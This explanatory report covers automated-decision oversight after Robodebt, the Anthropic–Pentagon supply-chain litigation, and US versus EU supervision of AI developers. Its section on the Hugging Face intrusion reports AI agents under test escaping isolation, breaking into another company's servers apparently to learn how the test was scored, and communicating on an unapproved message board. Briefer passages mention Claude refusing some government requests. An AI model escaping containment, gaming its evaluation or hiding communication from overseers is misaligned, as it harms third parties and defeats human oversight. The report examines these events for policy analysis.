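The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Agencies would explain their systems in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. Cabinet proposals would have to state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question. Officials would have a statutory duty to help the ombudsman.

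The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the reforms to budget proposals and to agencies' dealings with the ombudsman. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. From 10 December 2026, amendments to privacy law require federal agencies, among others, to disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of automated decisions.

The general framework still does not exist. Public consultation ended in January 2025, and by November 2026 the government had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had called for stronger regulation. In September she introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain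 them and allow a review.

The Dutch first changed the repayment rule, and since 2020 the law has allowed the tax authority to reduce demands that would cause disproportionate hardship. The government also opened a public register of algorithms in 2022 and gave the data protection authority a coordinating role in supervising them.

Since 2018, European data protection law has restricted decisions made solely by machines, but Dutch officials could argue that the restriction did not apply because a person examined each file the model selected. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in a case about German credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act adds duties for public bodies that use high-risk systems.

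Australia's new software for setting older people's level of home care resembles Robodebt in one respect. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, warned about the software in November 2026. Tin Tức TTXVN reports that it often underestimates what older people need and that human assessors are not allowed to correct its results.

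## Anthropic and the Department of War

The Dutch and Australian governments ran software that did what officials wanted, but in 2026 the United States government dealt with a supplier that objected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Two courts then reviewed parallel decisions, signed by the same official on the same day, and reached opposite results.

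### The contract and the clause

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those prohibitions were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

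The two prohibitions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude Gov to do, and it had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing a new military platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy in January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

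WFMD quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But the two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. Agencies are allowed to buy Americans' personal data, so the department could have used Claude to compile profiles of millions of people and still kept its promise to act lawfully. Under the clause, the main limit on weapons would have been a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite.

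### The ultimatum and the orders

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

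At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation in his own post and forbade anyone who did business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The California court explained in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that, under this ban, a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could no longer be a defence contractor.

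Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the formal reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed designations under two different statutes on 3 March, but on the morning of 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all the department's systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

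### Two statutes, two courts

Congress had given the secretary two similar powers to exclude risky suppliers. Under the later statute, challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the definitions that the cases depended on.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
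| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

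### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures on 26 March while the California case continued. In her final ruling in August, she sided with Anthropic on most of its claims.

The first was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found that motive in Hegseth's post, where he accused the company of "arrogance", and in Michael's memo, where he wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

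The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism. It argued that Anthropic had refused the clause, which was reason enough. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a risk, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond a customer's powers, and that the company would have won even under this more lenient test.

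Lin ruled that due process under the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk. The government had shown no urgency that justified skipping this step.

She also ruled that the designation violated the statute. Congress wrote Section 3252 to protect military networks from hostile sabotage, and the department's own 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that openly insisted on contract terms did not fit that description. The section did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as Just Security had also argued. The department conceded procedural errors, and its records did not show which milder measures it had considered.

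The factual case for the designation had also weakened. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new model before use. The government backed away from the claim.

The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers and so violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for agencies that had taken no action against Anthropic and, on one claim, for those that had taken only temporary steps. Both she and Anthropic accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

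### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation.

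Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the ruling on the word "manipulate". Anthropic had argued that the word must mean something sinister because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, but Katsas held that a person can manipulate a product with good motives. Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

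This reasoning let the majority accept Lin's reading that Section 3252 requires an adversary and still rule for the government. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. It held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse's summary indicates that she disagreed about the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

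Anthropic and the department had argued about contract terms, but the majority's ruling depends on what Anthropic trains into the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim about tampering after installation, but the judges thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. In its California briefs, the government stressed one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

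Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading any of them could qualify as a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. This slightly overstates his power, because the statute still requires him to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But this requirement restrains him only if judges examine his findings closely, and the majority largely deferred to him.

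### The government's case

The government's central argument is that its suppliers should not decide how the military acts. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that pays for them, but they cannot dismiss Anthropic's board. If a supplier may choose which lawful operations its product supports, its executives' convictions become limits on national defence. Many people would welcome the two limits Anthropic chose, but another supplier might forbid the use of its model to help defend an ally whose government it dislikes. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

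The second argument is that a buyer may reject a supplier it cannot rely on. An army can test a rifle until it knows how often it jams, but a model might refuse an order in a situation that nobody thought to test. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic said in December that the department would have to phone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to a restriction. Officers in combat can't wait for a company to answer. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in another operation, which RedState identifies as the January raid on Venezuela. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, but a commander could still reasonably wonder whether the company would object to a future operation.

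In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank that backed the government in court, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael extended this objection to contractors in a CNBC interview on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, so companies that build weapons could not depend on Claude. The ban he described goes well beyond the two restrictions in the court record, and RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

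These arguments amply justify ending the contract, and they give the department a reason to keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for it. But they do not justify taking navy contracts away from a shipbuilder that uses Claude to answer customers' emails, which Hegseth's post of 27 February would have done.

### The case against punishment

Anthropic's defenders accept that the government may choose its suppliers, but argue that it may not punish a company for criticising it. The company's lawyer told the appeals judges that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Lawfare also published the argument that the government needs no extraordinary powers to leave a vendor. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another vendor.

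The government's conduct is the best evidence for this view. In a single meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as a company essential to national security. The department pursued a deal with Anthropic after declaring it a threat. In April, officials discussed how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency began deploying it.

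Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimate comes from a party to the lawsuit, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company about the orders. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. That fear matters for oversight because suppliers are among the few outsiders who learn what a government wants from AI. The public heard about the dispute over surveillance because Anthropic and people close to the talks discussed it openly, and a supplier that expects to be punished for speaking will keep such demands to itself.

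The refusal and the criticism are hard to separate, though, because they came at the same time. A customer may distrust a supplier that argues with it in newspapers without wanting to silence it. The government pointed out that it kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, which suggests that speech was not the obstacle. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if the department would still have made a deal, the designation served to punish Anthropic and not to protect the military from Claude. Her reading fits the language of the posts better, but it doesn't explain as well the narrower designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, which a worried buyer might have wanted anyway.

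### What the courts settled

A court halted the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings within four weeks, much faster than courts responded to Robodebt or to the bulk collection of telephone records. Anthropic had advantages that most victims of those programmes lacked. It knew exactly what the government had done to it because the president and the secretary had announced it online. It could also pay for two lawsuits at once, and dozens of organisations and former officials filed briefs supporting it.

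The narrower exclusion stayed in effect throughout. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government had to win on only one statute, since either was enough to keep Claude out of the department's work. A legislature that gives the executive overlapping powers makes the courts' job harder, because a plaintiff has to defeat each power separately.

In April the appeals court cited the active military conflict as a reason not to interfere. That caution is also troubling because the president had started the conflict, the Iran war, without authorisation from Congress. If judges defer to the executive during a war, and the executive can start wars alone, it can obtain that deference by starting one.

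One court found unlawful retaliation and the other did not. The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains why they disagreed about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin was also judging the two posts, which were far more hostile than the formal documents, and the government could say this explains the free speech conflict. But she found the same motive in Michael's memo.

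Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling stretches the statute, excuses the lack of notice and conflicts with earlier decisions, including Lin's. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

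Neither lawsuit will settle whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Lin wrote in March that this public policy question was not for her court to answer, and if Anthropic won before the full D.C. Circuit, it would only regain its eligibility for contracts.

### Refusal by a company as a check

Like the South Korean officers who stalled on the night of martial law, Anthropic withheld cooperation that the executive needed. But the officers were hard to replace within an hour, while the department could turn to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the orders of 27 February. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer.

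A company's refusal is also hard to enforce after it has delivered the product. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic had not objected to such operations in general, but it might never have known if one of them had crossed either line.

The cost of refusing depends on a supplier's other customers. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small contractor that depends on military work could not have afforded to refuse. Management can also change its mind, and a threat to invoke the Defense Production Act may be enough to persuade it.

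If every frontier company instead kept the same two restrictions, the military would have no comparable supplier to turn to, and the refusal would work. But a handful of executives would then be setting defence policy for the whole country, which is what Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to do. Refusal by every company would therefore be more effective than refusal by one, but harder to defend democratically.

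### Limits set by a legislature

A third position is that setting these limits is the job of Congress, not of either side. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people alone would decide the fate of the armed forces. He did not mention Congress, through which the people also decide under the Constitution.

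Contract terms are a poor substitute for a statute. They bind one supplier, they expire with the contract, and the company can trade them away in private. They do not apply to systems the government builds itself. An executive order or a departmental directive covers more, but the officials it restrains can rewrite it.

The phrase "all lawful uses" restricts the government only where Congress has passed a rule. When a rule is vague, the executive's lawyers interpret it first, and they have found that a raid on a foreign capital was not a war and that every American's telephone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Congress could partly fix this by, for example, requiring a court order before agencies use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, and by specifying which weapons may fire without a person's approval. Missile defences would probably need to be exempt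 from human approval because they sometimes have only seconds to react.

Both sides' stated principles should lead them to accept such a law. The department says it wants only lawful uses, so by its own standard a statute would bind it. Amodei says existing law has not caught up with AI surveillance, and a new law could address that. Anthropic could still decline, as a matter of conscience, to sell for a use that Congress had allowed, but the public would no longer depend on its refusal.

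The main objection is that Congress may act badly or not at all. It has failed for years to settle the rules on searching Americans' messages, a far more familiar problem. A detailed statute could also become outdated within months, or forbid a defence needed against an enemy's new weapons. And a law may go unenforced, particularly when the military keeps the relevant uses secret. These are good reasons to write short prohibitions with reporting duties and to review them often, but not to leave the rules to a supplier's terms of service or a secretary's memo.

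A president who opposed the limits could also veto them, so supporters would probably have to attach them to the annual defence bill, as the government's allies hope to do with surveillance powers.

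## Voluntary and statutory supervision of AI companies in the United States and the European Union

The United States and the European Union oversee mostly the same AI developers, because the large American companies sell in both markets. The United States has relied on voluntary promises from these companies, while the EU passed a statute, the AI Act. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models.

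### The voluntary review of June 2026

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers to report the results of their safety tests. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order with a similar purpose but made compliance voluntary. By then Anthropic's Mythos model had caused concern in Washington and Brussels, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

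The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) focuses on AI models' ability to hack. Agencies develop classified tests of that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Because this period precedes the release to partners, rather than the public release as press accounts usually say, officials may see a model earlier than those accounts suggest.

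President Trump's AI cybersecurity order does not authorise officials to require a licence or approval. A developer can skip the review, and an agency that finds a model dangerous cannot use the order to stop its release. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much administrative machinery it sets up, which Congress could later make compulsory.

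The government already had a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In May, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them. But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Its previous director lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

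The administration finished the framework for the June review by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say that a review took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted Astra, its most capable model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Large companies therefore know rules that their smaller rivals cannot read.

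The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the review mainly gives the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which any state would keep to itself. That is a good reason to hide the results and the test questions, but not the procedure, because a foreign spy gains little from learning who conducts a review or what a company must hand over.

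### Four layers of control

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company promises to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems
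2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of its board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's design resembles financial auditing but has weaker safeguards. Companies choose their own auditors in both, but since 2002 a public board has inspected the financial auditors of listed companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor and passing a lenient test.

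The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, which a presidential accord cannot do.

The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. They are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Trump has called the accord morally binding, and the text says only that it "may make sense"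 to turn the commitments into law later.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, and the venture capitalist David Sacks among the outside participants.

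The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, and is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk, and lets the Force continue past the deadline or hand its work to an agency. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

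The Force's leaders still warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". No general federal rule required AI developers to notify anyone, so the warning relied on older laws. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes Clayton as saying that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. He is considering a reporting duty, and gave as a reason a case described by MeriTalk (2026). During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website.

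Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, so he will design the channel for developers to report their failures. He also oversees the military's adoption of AI, and he and Hegseth had Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. A developer that reports an accident to the Force is therefore telling a major customer that has already blacklisted one supplier. This arrangement has advantages, because Pentagon staff understand the systems and need to hear about faults quickly. In aviation, though, a separate board that neither buys nor licenses aircraft investigates crashes, so a manufacturer can answer its questions without thinking about the next contract.

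The Pentagon has also renamed its own AI office, and experts are urging it to tell the public as much as it did before (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force has no durable strategy backed by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. The next president could end the Force by announcement, which is how a president created it.

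### State laws and attempts to override them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report serious risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

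New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further than either by requiring safety audits. California followed in October 2026 with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. The White House Accord has no such process.

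Companies complain that they may face fifty different sets of rules, and a dangerous model can cause harm across state lines, so there is a real case for one national law. The attempts so far would mostly have removed state rules without replacing them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states. Only Congress, not the president acting by order, can override a state law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress have not agreed on whether to do so.

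### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of the accord into law, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. Another bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported in September that neither this "kill switch" bill nor a proposal for a national framework was close to passing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

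Democrats will set the agenda from January, but they disagree about how far to go, and Trump could veto what they pass. AP quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, as seeing "real dealmaking potential", partly because state laws have put pressure on the federal government. Companies want relief from those laws, and many legislators want binding federal duties, so a deal could trade one for the other. Any public benefit would depend on the federal duties being at least as strong as the state duties they replaced.

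*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission that would issue its first report within six months. Baird points out that CAISI's parent agency writes consensus standards and is not a regulator, so Congress first has to decide what supervisory capacity the government needs. She would require independent reviewers and a government safety review immediately. Without these interim rules, a commission would mostly give AI companies another six months without rules.

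### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

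Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can require a developer to correct a violation or reduce a serious risk, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of the same company's revenue. The company could challenge an EU fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change it.

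On 1 June the Commission confirmed a negotiated agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, two months before it could have compelled a developer to cooperate. The approaching powers may have helped, although Anthropic had also worked with American testers who had no such powers. The EU also has a voluntary code, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but signed Trump's accord a year later. The AI Act still applies to Meta, whereas a company that leaves the accord has no remaining obligations to the federal government under it.

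The Commission gained these powers only four months ago, and its competition cases against technology companies have often taken years. Its record cannot yet show how it would treat a company that refused to cooperate.

The act constrains governments much less than it constrains companies. It excludes military and national security uses, even when a private contractor operates the system. Police must register many of their high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. In the United States, the June order and the accord cover what developers build and set no rules for how police or the military use it.

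### Delay before a law applies

The AI Act requires risk management, human oversight and record-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare benefit or asylum. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

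Supporters wanted the delay because the standards bodies had not finished the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The European Parliament and the member states' governments approved the change in public, and either could have rejected it. The duties did not yet bind anyone, so official conduct did not depart from the law. On those grounds, the delay was an ordinary correction rather than drift.

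Some of the postponed duties apply to governments themselves, including welfare offices and border police, so the governments that voted for the delay benefited from it. The original act had already given public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. Critics also see the delay as a concession to companies that had lobbied for more time. Postponing the duties once because standards were missing is defensible. If legislators move the date again once the standards exist, the EU will keep announcing limits on automated government and never apply them. Practice would still match the amended text, so this would not be drift in the strict sense, but benefits claimants would be no better protected.

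### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Also in August, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

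| | US federal government | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did OpenAI have to tell? | Nobody, under the June order | Probably nobody | The AI Office, if the act covered the test |
| Who could investigate? | FTC, Justice Department, Congress | Attorney general | The Commission, but with full powers only from 2 August |
| Who could order a halt? | A court | A court | The Commission, for sales in the EU but not for the test |

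Under California's act, the answer depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, so a prosecutor could argue that the last condition applied. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did, despite having an interest in the outcome.

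The EU's code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the duty applied, the deadline was 25 July. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so a model already on sale would be covered more clearly than an unreleased one. An unreleased model that has broken out of its laboratory and into another company's servers is arguably in real-world conditions, even though its developer never intended that. The EU should settle whether the exemption applies in such cases, since developers test their most dangerous models before they sell them.

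Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. The FTC and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Criminal prosecution would be harder because the main federal hacking law requires intent, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. METR produced one of the fullest outside accounts, but it had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records.

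Nobody in government could have stopped the attack in time, because it lasted three days and OpenAI took another week to trace it. A reporting deadline of 24 hours or 15 days begins only when the company knows about an incident, so it does not help with incidents the company misses. The early-warning system Michael is designing will have the same limit. A rule on how developers isolate and monitor dangerous tests would have addressed the cause. The accord's first commitment comes close to such a rule, but no official can enforce it. The AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks could support such a rule if the duty applies to tests on American servers.

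After the event, the EU's powers were better suited to the problem. From August the Commission could demand OpenAI's records and, if it found a serious risk, restrict the released model across the EU. In the United States, OpenAI itself decided whether to pause, and it announced on 18 August that it had halted part of its training for two weeks.

### The defence of voluntary rules

Voluntary rules can be adopted quickly. The six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. By contrast, the AI Act's main high-risk duties will start more than six years after the Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Officials can also revise a voluntary test as soon as a new danger appears, while a legislature may set a threshold that soon becomes obsolete. Companies may also be more candid with officials who work with them than with officials who could prosecute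 them. CAISI received models without their safeguards, and Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue for this reason.

The administration's main argument is competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Clayton argues that coming second would increase the risks, because adversaries would have the better systems. If he is right, a rule that slowed American developers could make Americans less safe even if it prevented some accidents.

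Competition with China is a good argument against stopping AI development for years, as Sanders proposes, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report break-ins or admit auditors, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. Better security rules could even help the United States keep its lead by making models harder to steal. The accord's speed is also easy to overstate, because although it took days to sign, its auditors need not be in place until the end of December. California's reporting law took effect nine months before anyone signed the accord. A legislature can also get some flexibility by writing the duty into a statute and letting an agency update the tests.

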